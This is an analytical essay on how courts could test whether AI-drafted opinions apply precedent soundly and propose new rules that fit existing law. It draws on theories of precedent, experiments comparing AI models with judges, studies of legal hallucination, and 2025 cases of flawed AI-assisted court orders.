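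Suppose the state excuses a late appeal only if the cause was outside the litigant's control, the litigant acted promptly after learning of the problem, and the delay didn't harm the other side. One draft describes the test as "a cause outside the litigant's control and prompt action" and grants the excuse. This omits the harm requirement, and if the court publishes the opinion, a later litigant may rely on the shorter version. Another draft keeps all three requirements but says the cause must be "extraordinary", which might exclude ordinary mail delays. Neither draft uses a phrase like "we now hold" to signal a new rule, and a citation checker would flag neither because their citations are genuine.

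A drafter can also narrow an old holding by adding a required fact to it. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, calls this restrictive reinterpretation and gives an example from the House of Lords, formerly the highest court in the United Kingdom. Under an old doctrine, employers weren't liable when one of their employees injured another. The House of Lords read its precedents as covering only employees engaged in the same activity, so the precedents remained in force but applied to fewer people.

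A human attorney may do these things deliberately or carelessly, and so may an AI, in whatever sense an AI does anything deliberately. Either way, evaluators have to compare each statement of law in the draft with the passage it cites and ask whether any realistic case would come out differently under the two versions.

### Dworkin's approach: fit and justification

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin is the best-known source of the idea that a reading of the law must both fit past decisions and justify them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, courts must apply the principles that best fit and justify the results of past decisions taken together. A principle fits those results if it accounts for them, and justifies them if it is also a good reason for deciding cases that way.

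Suppose the state has two more decisions on late appeals. In one, the court excused a prisoner whose notice was seven days late because guards held on to it. In the other, it refused to excuse a litigant who filed twelve days late because a lawyer wrote down the wrong deadline. All three results fit the principle that litigants shouldn't lose an appeal because of delays caused by outsiders. They also fit the principle that courts excuse any delay shorter than ten days.

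The outsider principle justifies the results better because the ten-day principle would just replace the legislature's existing deadline with a longer one. Still, an evaluator who cares most about predictable deadlines might prefer the ten-day principle because anyone can apply it with a calendar.

This approach helps explain why judges write at length about their reasons and why they may distinguish a case when those reasons don't apply. But the encyclopedia notes that courts distinguish precedents for any good reason, including reasons unrelated to the original justification. It also notes that if a precedent's justification were binding, courts would have to accept every good analogy, which they don't.

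It is hard for a court to test whether a new rule fits precedent because evaluators need to know the whole area of law, and their answers will depend partly on their political and moral views. They may need to start with a narrower question.

### Horty's approach: ranking the reasons

The legal philosopher Grant Lamond argued in *Do precedents create rules?* (2005) that a precedent records a decision on the balance of reasons in one case, rather than laying down a rule as a statute does. On his view, later courts must treat that decision as correct. The philosopher John Horty turned this idea into a formal "reason model", which Mullins sets out and extends.

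In the model, factors are legally relevant facts that favor one side. A decided case consists of all its factors, the factors favoring the winner that the court relied on, and the result. By deciding the case, the court ranks the factors it relied on above any factor or combination of factors that favored the losing side.

*U* < *V* means that the set of factors *V* outranks the set *U*. A decision establishes *U* < *V* if *U* contains only factors for the losing side that were present in the case, and *V* contains only factors for the winning side, including all those the court relied on. A body of decisions is inconsistent if its decisions establish both *U* < *V* and *V* < *U* for any two sets. If the existing body is consistent, a court may make a new decision that keeps it consistent.

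In the mail case, let *m* be the mail delay, which favors an excuse, and *n* be the lack of proof of the mailing date, which counts against an excuse. The court relied on *m*, so the precedent establishes {*n*} < {*m*}.

Suppose a second litigant files late, again with a mail delay and no proof of mailing. Draft A refuses to excuse the late filing because the proof is missing. This implies that the missing proof outweighs the mail delay, or {*m*} < {*n*}, which contradicts the precedent. A lower court can't adopt Draft A, even if it is well written or describes a better policy, since requiring receipts discourages lying. The highest court has already weighed these two facts against each other.

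Suppose instead that the second litigant also had a lawyer, and call that factor *l*. Draft B refuses an excuse because a litigant with a lawyer should have avoided the problem. This reasoning implies {*m*} < {*l*}. The precedent never compared a mail delay with having a lawyer, so Draft B does not contradict it and is a permitted distinction.

If an appeals court publishes Draft B, the draft adds to the ranking. The next litigant with a lawyer and a mail delay will lose unless the judge finds another relevant difference. Draft B therefore contains a new legal rule, even if it reads like a short explanation of why one litigant lost.

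Draft B would not be permitted if the first litigant had also had a lawyer. The highest court would then have granted the excuse to someone with a lawyer, so refusing it because a litigant had one would imply that the court had decided the first case wrongly. This would be true even if the court's opinion never mentioned the lawyer. Evaluators therefore need the precedent's facts as well as its stated reasons.

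Opinions often leave facts out. If the opinion in the mail case doesn't mention a lawyer, an AI might wrongly assume there wasn't one. Mullins warns against routinely assuming a fact was absent because information about it is missing. A fact that helps one side when present also doesn't always help the other side when absent. In a trade secrets case, a bribe to one of the plaintiff's employees favors the plaintiff, but the lack of a bribe doesn't favor the defendant.

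This model is hard to apply to decisions that give no reasons. *The Holistic Theory of Precedent* (Capps, 2026) offers a rival account that covers them. On this view, a court assumes that what the precedent stands for is true and adjusts its other beliefs to fit, so even an unexplained judgment that one defendant is liable on one set of facts has consequences for later cases. An evaluator grading a draft that relies on an unexplained order could ask what else a judge would have to believe if that order was right.

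### Why consistency isn't enough

Suppose Draft C refuses an excuse because the second litigant used a blue envelope. The first litigant's envelope was white, so the court in the earlier case never weighed this fact. If someone enters the blue envelope as a factor against an excuse, Draft C passes the consistency check, just as Draft B does. The model compares the factors people enter but doesn't determine which facts should count as factors.

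The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a better standard for distinctions, under which the court must ask whether the new fact provides a better justification against the earlier result than the earlier facts did alone. A blue envelope clearly doesn't, but having a lawyer might, because lawyers know that deadlines are strict and that a mailing receipt costs very little.

That argument supports a narrower rule than the one in Draft B. A lawyer can't make the mail faster but can get a receipt, so a rule that litigants with lawyers need proof of mailing would be easier to defend than a rule that they can never rely on a mail delay. Both rules are consistent with the precedent, but only the narrower one would let a litigant whose lawyer kept the receipt rely on the delay.

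Silly distinctions are a particular problem when there are many factors. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) discusses a set of 26 factors, which can combine in 2^26 ways, or about 67 million, so a court can nearly always find some difference from a precedent. The paper recommends comparing cases one issue at a time. No issue in its example has more than five factors, so at most 32 decisions would settle any one issue, and fewer than 150 would settle all of them.

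For late appeals, the relevant issues might be the cause of the delay, the litigant's diligence and any harm to the other side. Evaluators will catch most absurd distinctions if they ask which of these issues each one relates to. Having a lawyer is relevant to diligence, but the color of an envelope has no obvious connection to any of the three. Someone still has to judge whether a claimed connection is serious, because a fluent drafter could write that sorting machines struggle to read blue envelopes, so a diligent litigant would have used white.

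Rewording a precedent can also defeat the consistency check by adding a fact the court didn't rely on. Suppose the highest court mentioned in the mail case that the litigant phoned the clerk the day after the deadline, but relied only on the mail delay. Draft D says the court granted the excuse because of both the mail delay and the phone call, then refuses an excuse to a litigant who didn't phone and has no proof of mailing. If *c* is the phone call, Draft D has replaced {*n*} < {*m*} with {*n*} < {*m*, *c*}. The reworded precedent no longer settles whether a mail delay alone outweighs missing proof, so Draft D can reach the same result as Draft A without appearing to contradict the precedent.

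| Draft | Reason for refusing the excuse | Consistent with the precedent? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No proof of the mailing date | No | The highest court has already rejected this reason |
| B | The litigant had a lawyer | Yes | The rule may be too broad |
| C | The envelope was blue | Yes, if envelope color counts as a factor | The difference doesn't matter |
| D | No proof of mailing, and no phone call to the clerk | Only as Draft D describes the precedent | The holding has an added condition |

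Mullins shows formally that distinguishing adds information to the ranking, while this kind of rewording removes it. He treats rewording as a limited form of overruling, which suggests leaving it to courts that have the power to overrule. If courts could reword freely, they could reduce every precedent to its facts and result, and the reasons judges gave would no longer constrain anyone. Mullins thinks later decisions provide some protection against this. If courts in three more opinions have granted excuses because of a mail delay without mentioning a phone call, it is much harder to claim that the call was essential.

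Courts may face fewer open questions as decisions accumulate. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a hypothetical court deciding whether a moped counts as a prohibited vehicle. The court says yes because mopeds reach speeds dangerous to pedestrians, and it ranks that reason above the moped's recreational use. A later court must then reach the same result for a motorized scooter that poses the same danger, but not for a child's tricycle. But each new kind of scooter may have a feature that no court has weighed, and more decisions create more chances for conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one precedent requires a ruling for the plaintiff and another requires a ruling for the defendant in the same new case. No draft can be consistent with both, so evaluators should check whether the draft acknowledges the conflict and explains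 which precedent controls.

### A scoring procedure for new rules

The reason model works best for finding contradictions, and Dworkin's approach works best for judging whether a distinction makes sense. A court could use both in the blind comparison from the previous section.

Two lawyers who have no other role in the test would first prepare a sheet for each case. It would list the binding precedents, their facts and the reasons the courts gave, in the courts' own words, along with the issues and any facts the opinions leave unclear. They should finish it before anyone sees a draft, so that a persuasive draft can't influence which facts seem relevant. The evaluators would then take these steps:

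1. Compare each statement of law in the draft with the passage it cites, and mark any difference that could change the result of a realistic case. Each such difference counts as a new rule.
2. Decide whether the draft follows, distinguishes, extends or overrules each precedent on the sheet, and whether the court has the power to do that.
3. Check the draft's ranking of reasons against the precedents as the sheet describes them. Count an unauthorized contradiction as a serious error, because the draft misstates binding law.
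4. For each distinction or extension, write one sentence explaining why the difference or similarity matters. If nobody can write that sentence, the new rule fails.
5. Apply the rule to the facts of the earlier cases and to several invented ones that the two lawyers prepared in advance.
6. Say whether they would adopt the rule, which is the persuasion criterion applied to the rule itself.

Applying Draft B's rule to invented cases would probably expose its weakness. One litigant has a lawyer and a receipt that proves timely mailing, and another has a lawyer who was in the hospital that week. Evaluators who liked Draft B in the original case may hesitate when they see that these two would also lose under its rule. They could reject the broad rule and still agree that the original litigant should lose.

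The court should report contradictions of precedent separately from the share of proposed rules that evaluators would adopt. Suppose 60 test cases call for a new rule. The AI contradicts a precedent in two of them, while the human attorneys do so in an average of three. The evaluators would adopt 36 of the AI's rules and an average of 41 of the attorneys'. The AI is then slightly better at avoiding contradictions but worse at proposing rules that experienced lawyers want. If the gap in adopted rules is too large to be due to chance, it is the kind of weakness Volokh had in mind, even if the AI is excellent at routine opinions.

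A random sample of the court's work probably wouldn't show whether the AI's new rules fit precedent. If 6% of opinions propose new rules, a random test of 50 cases would include about three that do. The court has to seek out cases that need new rules, and should also include some that look as if they do but don't. Without that second group, it won't notice an AI that invents a distinction when it should follow precedent.

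### Disagreement and judicial philosophy

Evaluators shouldn't settle every question by vote. If nine of them think a draft is consistent with precedent and the tenth points to a binding decision that contradicts the draft, somebody should read that decision, because a majority vote can't remove a contradiction. The court could send such disputes to a lawyer outside the panel, who would see the precedent and the disputed passage but not the vote.

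Voting makes more sense for deciding whether a distinction is justified and whether the rule is a good one. The court should record how evaluators split on the AI's draft and compare that with how they split on human drafts in the same case. If they divide six to four over every draft, the legal question is probably difficult. If they accept the human drafts nine to one but divide over the AI's, the AI's draft is more likely to be the problem.

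Some disagreements among evaluators come from their judicial philosophies. Volokh notes that they may differ over whether to read statutes by their text or their purpose, whether the common law should aim at efficiency or at respecting rights and duties, and whether predictable rules are better than flexible ones. Suppose a panel has five textualists, who give most weight to a statute's words, and five purposivists, who give more weight to what the legislature was trying to achieve. All the textualists approve of an AI's rule, but only two of the purposivists do. The rule has 70% support, but a panel with more purposivists could have rejected it.

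Some writers expect AI judging to suit one judicial philosophy in particular. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a country in 2030 where a language model called "Judge.AI" applies statutes to facts and lets people find out in advance how it would rule. He argues that anyone who takes textualism seriously has to welcome such a system. Volokh had already answered a similar suggestion from Richard Posner, a federal judge and legal scholar, by pointing out that pragmatists could have an AI too, as long as it wrote opinions they found sound.

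Volokh expects developers to build rival AI judges with different philosophies, and thinks choosing among them may remain a political process. The evaluators could be presidents and senators, or experts whom voters elect. They could give an AI test cases on divisive issues, which human nominees usually refuse to discuss because they might feel bound by their answers later.

A court choosing an AI staff attorney has a simpler option, because a judge still decides the case. The court can tell the AI to draft using a particular method and have evaluators who favor that method grade the result. A purposivist judge needs an assistant that can write a good purposivist opinion, even if the textualists on the panel dislike it. The panel should still count contradictions of precedent for every method, since purposivist and textualist judges must both follow binding precedent.

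### Fitting and being seen to fit

Volokh asks whether evaluators think a new rule fits precedent, and they could be wrong. They might miss a decision that the draft left out, or misjudge the draft because they dislike the precedent. Evaluators who think the highest court should have required a mailing receipt, for example, may find Draft A sensible. The instructions should tell evaluators to treat binding precedents as correct, as the judge would have to.

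A court can usually check for contradictions by reading the precedents instead of relying on the panel's impressions. The check still takes some judgment, because people have to choose the factors. But once they agree that the highest court weighed a mail delay against missing proof, Draft A contradicts that court's decision no matter how many evaluators like it.

Justification is different because some disputes are what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as legally indeterminate, meaning that more than one result would be acceptable. The arguments on each side may be equally strong, or there may be no rational way to rank them. In such cases, the considered opinion of well-informed evaluators may be the best evidence available, and Volokh's standard is hard to improve on.

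Courts could collect some evidence by tracking how judges treat the AI's rules after publication. Lower courts have to follow a binding rule whether or not they like it, so a large number of citations proves little. Courts would learn more if judges kept distinguishing the rule or if courts in other states considered and rejected it. This evidence takes years to accumulate. A court could try to save time by testing the AI on old cases whose later history is known, but the AI may have learned that history in training.

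### Volokh on judges as law developers

Volokh is more optimistic about AI judges shaping legal rules than his condition for review might suggest. He points out that most cases that develop the law concern technical questions about statutes or modest changes to the common law. Even at the US Supreme Court, about half of the decisions in the 2010 to 2017 terms were unanimous, and at most two justices dissented in more than two-thirds. He sees no reason to prefer human judges for this work if an AI's opinions persuade evaluators at least as often as theirs do.

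Volokh takes the need to foresee a rule's consequences more seriously. Draft B might lead lawyers to mail notices earlier, or lead a few litigants to dismiss their lawyers before filing an appeal. He accepts that AI may never predict such effects well. He adds that an AI with this weakness couldn't write good briefs on these questions either, so the problem might appear before anyone considered making it a judge.

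He also suggests that one AI design might be best at applying law and another at developing it. If a court's usual drafter is bad at new rules, the court could then use a second system instead of human review, although that system would have to pass the same test.

An AI might also preserve the values of the time when its developers built it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said in Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) that an algorithm could have produced *Dred Scott* or *Korematsu*, Supreme Court decisions that people now consider morally wrong. He worried that it wouldn't recognize its mistake decades later. Volokh would have the evaluators choose new AI judges about every three years. The evaluators could serve staggered eighteen-year terms so that the law didn't change with every shift in public mood.

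In the same Axios report, Volokh said people might still have to take over cases that require new law. In his article, he limits this mainly to the most divisive questions. He suggests that an all-human "Highest Constitutional Council", chosen more for wisdom and moral character than for legal skill, could review an AI Supreme Court's decisions on subjects such as abortion or gun rights. A rule about late appeals and mailing receipts would probably never reach the council, though it could determine whether thousands of people get to appeal.

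## How well do AI systems apply settled law and propose new rules?

An AI staff attorney could do one part of the job well and another badly. In the late-appeal cases, it might excuse every litigant whom the precedent protects, but write opinions that get the record wrong or skip the other side's best argument. Or it might get both the results and the opinions right, but propose a rule about website crashes that conflicts with earlier decisions. Volokh's condition is mainly about the new rule. Researchers have mostly tested whether AI systems reach the right result, which is much easier to score.

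### Results under settled law

Two experiments compare AI systems with federal judges. The first, *Judge AI* (Eric Posner and Saran, 2026), gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The case came from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military commander had supported forces that attacked civilians, and the question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he specifically directed his support toward the forces' crimes.

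The appeal had four versions, which combined two precedents with two descriptions of the defendant. One precedent required proof of specific direction, which favored reversing the conviction, and the other did not, which favored affirming it. The defendant had either expressed regret and joined a reconciliation commission or ridiculed the tribunal. GPT-4o decided each version 25 times. When the precedent favored affirming, it affirmed in 49 of 50 runs, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. The judges were influenced by the defendant's character, but precedent had no significant effect on their decisions. When the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent favored affirming, GPT-4o affirmed every time, compared with only 40% of the judges.

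GPT-4o followed precedent less faithfully than this suggests. When the precedent favored reversal, GPT-4o still affirmed in about 76% of runs, perhaps because appeals courts usually affirm and its training data reflects that. The precedent was also persuasive, not binding, so a judge could decline to follow it without making a legal error. GPT-4o worked partly from summaries because the trial judgments averaged about 164,000 words, more than it could process at once.

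Posner and Saran first posted these results in January 2025, and their later reruns on newer models mostly match them. Gemini 3 Pro, which read the full documents, responded to precedent and ignored sympathy. GPT-4.1 was an exception and, at one setting, tended to rule against the precedent.

In the second experiment, reported in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a much more ordinary case, a car accident dispute that the law professors Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges in 2017 and 2018. A passenger suffers $750,000 worth of pain, scarring and similar harm in a crash while her friend is driving. The judge has to decide whether to apply Kansas law, which caps such damages at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which has no cap. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, after the judges had taken part.

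Which state's law applies depends on where the judge sits. Wyoming has a firm rule that judges apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In South Dakota, judges use a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where the driver and passenger both lived. In every version of the case, the two friends lived in one of the states and crashed in the other, so a Wyoming judge and a South Dakota judge should have reached opposite answers. The versions also differed in whether the passenger or the driver was more sympathetic. GPT-5 decided each of the eight versions 25 times.

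GPT-5 reached the designers' answer in all 200 runs, and 52% of the judges did. Sympathy had no significant effect on either. But the judges did much better under Wyoming's rule than under South Dakota's standard:

| Who decided | Wyoming rule | South Dakota standard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | 10 of 13 (77%) | 22 of 48 (46%) | 32 of 61 (52%) |
| GPT-5 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 200 of 200 |
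| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Posner and Saran doubt that all 26 of the South Dakota judges who gave the other answer were wrong. South Dakota follows the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, which tells judges to weigh several connections to each state, including where the injury happened and where the parties lived. The Restatement says only that a shared home state is "likely" to have the most significant relationship when the issue is damages. One judge chose Kansas law because the rental car, the crash and the medical treatment were all in Kansas. That judge may have been using the discretion the standard gives rather than making an error.

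Some judges may also have wanted to do justice to a badly injured passenger. Only 31% of the judges applied the cap, although the designers' answer called for it in 46% of their cases. The sample is too small to establish a bias against caps, but two of the three Wyoming judges who gave the wrong answer cited a public policy exception that let them avoid the cap. Legal realists, who argue that judges decide partly on moral and policy grounds, think such departures sometimes improve the law.

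Discretion doesn't fully explain the results, though. Fourteen of the 26 South Dakota judges wrote that the driver and passenger lived in different states. The driver had moved by the time of the lawsuit, so that was true then, but the standard concerns where they lived at the time of the accident. These judges misread the law, and GPT-5 didn't. In fairness, the judges had only 50 minutes and no clerks.

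GPT-5's perfect score, which Gemini 3 Pro matched, is good evidence that a strong model with the right sources will apply a clear rule and ignore irrelevant details. But the score covers only one legal question in eight versions, and 200 runs of one model are not equivalent to decisions by 200 different judges. Both sides' briefs also set out the issue, and the file contained every authority they cited.

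Weaker models scored lower, from 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 50% for Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 chose the law of the friends' home state every time, even in Wyoming, where the rule requires the law of the state where the accident happened. A draft with that mistake would seriously misstate binding law but read like competent legal analysis.

Posner thinks even GPT-5's consistency may be a weakness. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he noted that law students also apply rules rigidly and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. In the war crimes experiment, 91 students had decided much as GPT-4o did. Rigidity is less of a problem in a staff attorney than in a judge, because the judge can still decide that the case calls for something other than the attorney's rigidly correct draft. But the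 judge can do that only by reading the draft before release.

Telling GPT-4o which judicial philosophy to use did not make it less formalistic. Posner and Saran gave it the version of the case with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent for affirming, and told it to decide the case under each of five philosophies, including legal realism. It affirmed every time. As a realist, it only added policy reasons for the result it had already reached as a formalist. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but a judge who asks for a purposivist opinion should check that the method affects the reasoning and not just the vocabulary.

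### Finding the law

Both experiments gave the AI its legal sources, but a staff attorney usually has to find some of them. AI systems doing legal research have often invented cases and statutes or misstated the contents of real ones.

In a 2024 study that Posner and Saran cite, general-purpose models hallucinated, or gave false information, in response to 58% to 88% of legal queries. Legal research products retrieve real documents before they answer, and this reduces hallucinations. Even so, Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, cite an evaluation, co-written by one of them, in which leading products hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. Those figures are shares of answers, not of citations, and they describe older versions of the products.

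No comparable rate seems to exist for the products on sale in late 2026. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which sell the best-known ones, opted out of other efforts to compare providers. Ho and Martin report some individual tests, and several are discouraging. When researchers asked Westlaw's survey tool for every federal crime in the US Code, it found fewer than half as many provisions as Google's Gemini Deep Research did, and it invented 121.

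In an August 2026 test, the Westlaw tool and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were each asked to compare several states' open-meetings laws. For Pennsylvania, the Westlaw tool instead analyzed a law on funding municipal pensions, and it gave no answer for Tennessee, which does have an open-meetings law. Claude also made mistakes, but its answer was substantially more complete and accurate for at least seven of ten states. This comparison is small, but it is a reason not to assume that a legal publisher's product is safer than a general-purpose model.

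A public database now lists more than 1,800 court decisions worldwide that discuss proven or suspected AI hallucinations. The list shows that hallucinations are still reaching courts, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings and orders people prepared correctly with AI.

AI systems can also miss authorities without inventing any. Ho and Martin asked Claude Fable 5 to find weaknesses in how a federal agency had answered public comments on repealing its environmental rules. In 18 minutes, it searched a docket of 88,800 comments, read more than 500,000 words and wrote a memo with accurate-looking page references. They discovered only by inspecting its search steps that it had retrieved just the top ten results of each search. Someone who checked every citation in that memo could find them all genuine and still not know that an important objection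 was missing.

### Writing a sound opinion

A good opinion has to reach the correct result, cite real sources, get the facts right, answer the losing side's arguments and give reasons that support the result. GPT-5 explained its decisions well on a small scale. Posner and Saran found its explanations in the car accident case clear, accurate and well written every time. But they had asked for only one paragraph, and they knew GPT-5 had written it.

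In the blind comparison, published in May 2026, law professors preferred AI answers about 75% of the time. Those answers came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, according to ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* reports that the researchers matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure, so the professors were not simply rewarding longer answers. However, Ho and Martin note that colleagues flagged nearly 40% of one professor's answers as harmful, so the professors' average of 12% includes at least one very weak performer.

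Comparing answers in pairs, as the professors did, may also be a better way to judge legal writing than giving marks. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes an experiment in which practicing attorneys assessed answers at three quality levels. The attorneys recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly when they compared pairs, but barely recovered it when they scored answers against a marking guide. But the researchers had deliberately made the weaker answers worse in every respect, and two real drafts are more likely to have different strengths.

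AI systems have done much worse when they had to write a whole judgment. Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, must write a judgment in two hours as part of an exam. For *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues gave three models this task, and the official committee graded the results. The pass mark was 50 out of 100. GPT-4.1 scored 37, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 30, and Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model, scored 8. The committee would have failed all three for fundamental errors even if their scores had been higher.

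Every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions. Claude reached a largely correct result but cited articles that don't exist, misjudged deadlines and divided the costs wrongly. GPT-4.1 stated its decision in the proper form but supported it with irrelevant or misapplied rulings. A judge would have to check the sources to find such mistakes, because they aren't apparent from the result.

The same models did respectably on questions with fixed answers. Bielik got 70% on the exam's multiple-choice section. On 101 earlier cases, GPT-4.1 averaged 98.6% accuracy on yes-or-no questions about formalities, such as whether the person who filed the appeal had authority to do so. A court that tested only these skills would have badly overestimated how well the models could write a judgment.

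The exam supports only limited conclusions because each model wrote one judgment, in one specialized field, and all three models are now old. Some of the lost marks were for missing signatures and dates, which a template could supply. Format was also a problem in *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), a study of Indian legal exams, which left drafting out of its main comparison because of the strict layout rules. A grader called the one trial draft "not evaluable". Citing the wrong provisions is a much more serious problem than bad layout, which a court can easily fix.

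*AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested appellate drafting on a larger scale, using 7,351 Chinese trial judgments from 2021 to 2024, each matched with the judgment on appeal. The models received the trial judgment and any new facts, and had to write the appeal court's judgment. In 67% of cases, the best system correctly predicted whether the court had affirmed or reversed. It ran the Qwen3-235B model in four steps: identifying the disputed issues, finding the relevant law, predicting the result and writing the judgment. Without those steps, the same model was correct in 61% of cases. Two models built for law scored only 35% and 37%.

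Chinese appeal courts affirmed in 89% of the cases in the collection. If the test cases had the same mix, always answering "affirm" would have beaten every model, and the best system must have reversed many judgments that the real court upheld. GPT-4o had the opposite tendency in the war crimes case, so a court can't assume that AI drafters will err in the same direction.

The models in *AppellateGen* did not see the parties' arguments, which in a real appeal identify the alleged mistakes, and any staff attorney would struggle without them. The strongest general-purpose models tested were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, both from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best systems can do at the end of 2026. The scores still show that dividing the work into steps improved the drafts, so a court has to test the whole drafting system it plans to use, including the steps around the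 model.

### Handling precedent and proposing new rules

To propose a rule that fits the precedents, a drafter has to know which ones are still good law, notice how the new case differs from them and judge whether the differences matter. Researchers have tested some of these skills separately.

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, used 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one. They gave each model the full text of the later decision and asked which case or cases it had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%. Some wrong answers left out one of two overruled cases. Others named a case the Court had merely cited, or one that didn't appear in the opinion.

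GPT-5 was correct on 82% of the decisions from 1954 onward but on only 35% of those from before 1882, a sample of just 17. The researchers also asked it directly whether the later case had overruled the earlier one, and it answered no 55 times, although the correct answer was always yes. An opinion that relies on an overruled case misstates binding law, so a court should check the status of every precedent separately instead of relying on the system that drafted the opinion.

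The top model now scores nearly 89% on *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal reasoning tasks, according to Ho and Martin. But *LegalBench*'s overruling task is simpler than the one behind these results. The model only has to decide whether a short excerpt overrules something, which it can often tell from the wording of one sentence. The Supreme Court decisions had a median length of about 17,600 words, and the model had to work out which of the many cases in them the Court was rejecting.

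Judging which differences matter proved even harder. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2025) represents cases as lists of factors, much as Horty's model does, and links each factor to the broader legal concern it supports. Suppose the litigant in the mail precedent phoned the clerk promptly and the new litigant didn't. The new litigant's opponent can cite this as a difference in diligence. The difference is significant if nothing else in the new case shows diligence, but it matters less if the new litigant showed diligence by mailing the notice two weeks early.

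Six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were good at listing differences between cases that had just four factors each. They were right 65% to 92% of the time about whether a particular difference could be emphasized or downplayed, but only 11% to 34% of the time when they had to find all the significant differences between two cases. The models also did more reasoning before wrong answers than before right ones, so a court shouldn't treat a long analysis as a sign that the AI has drawn a distinction correctly.

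An answer failed if it missed even one significant difference or included one too many. A program generated the cases and worked out the answers from fixed rules, while real lawyers argue about which differences matter. A drafter also needs only one significant difference to distinguish a precedent. The low scores are more worrying for drafts that follow a precedent, because a drafter who overlooks a significant difference may apply the old rule to a case where it doesn't belong.

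Real case files don't come with a list of legal factors, so the drafter has to identify them, and similar facts can count as different factors. In trade secrets law, whether competitors could have discovered a secret by taking the product apart is a separate factor from whether the defendant actually did so. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) uses this pair as an example and looks for signs of legal factors inside models. This research may eventually help explain why a model misses such a distinction, but it doesn't measure how well models handle these distinctions in the opinions they draft.

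Newer models can still make mistakes when given a false account of a precedent. Ho and Martin had an AI answer questions from the oral argument in *TikTok v. Garland*, a federal appeals case. Its answers were impressive, and on one question it immediately made arguments that the government's lawyer had reached only after a judge pressed him. But when a question misdescribed an earlier Supreme Court holding, the model accepted the description and reasoned from it. The earlier case was real, so looking up the citation would not have exposed the error. An AI staff attorney that did the same with a judge's outline or a party's brief could write a new rule that follows from the false holding.

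None of these experiments, and apparently no other published test, had an AI write full opinions that proposed new rules and then had evaluators judge whether the rules fit existing law. The tests of overruling and distinguishing also used models from 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. So nobody yet knows whether the best current systems are bad at proposing new rules in the way Volokh had in mind, or better at it than human staff attorneys.

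A high score on settled law can't fill this gap, and the South Dakota results suggest one way it could mislead. GPT-5 chose the law of the friends' home state in all 100 runs, under a standard that arguably allows either answer. Each decision is easy to defend. But if South Dakota's courts decided every such case that way in published opinions, their flexible standard would become a fixed rule, even though no single draft contained one. Klerman and Spamann think the state's highest court had already moved in that direction, and perhaps a fixed rule would be an improvement. Courts would have to give an AI many different cases under the same standard and look at the pattern of results to find out whether it is making that choice for them, because evaluators who read one opinion at a time would find nothing to object to.

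## What has gone wrong when AI-assisted court orders were issued unchecked?

In the summer of 2025, two American federal courts released orders containing false statements, and each judge later confirmed that a staff member had used a general-purpose AI tool. Both judges already required several rounds of review before release, but in each case an early draft reached the public docket without that review. These cases show what can happen when AI-assisted drafts take effect unread, but they aren't tests of Volokh's proposal, because neither court had decided to trust AI.

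### The New Jersey securities case

On June 30, 2025, Julien Neals, a federal trial judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against CorMedix, which had sought federal approval for a treatment for catheter-related infections. The shareholders say that directors and officers misled them in press releases, earnings calls and regulatory filings.

Three weeks later, the company's lawyer, Andrew Lichtman, wrote to the court about errors in the opinion. According to Grassley (2025), who wrote to Neals as chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, the opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they say they never made, quoted court decisions that don't contain the quoted words, and misstated the outcomes of cited cases. The first kind of error is especially bad in a case like this one, because whether executives misled investors can depend on their exact words.

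Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. CorMedix wasn't asking him to reconsider the result, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. In late August, he filed a corrected opinion that again refused to dismiss the suit, as Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports. The mistakes didn't change the result, but they were serious because the first opinion relied on quotations that don't exist.

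Lichtman's letter didn't mention AI. Neals (2025) gave the explanation in an October letter to the Administrative Office of the US Courts, which was to pass his answers on to Grassley. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on the opinion, without permission and without telling anyone. Neals already prohibited using generative AI to research or draft opinions, as did the intern's law school. But Neals had told his staff about his rule only verbally, and he has since put it in writing.

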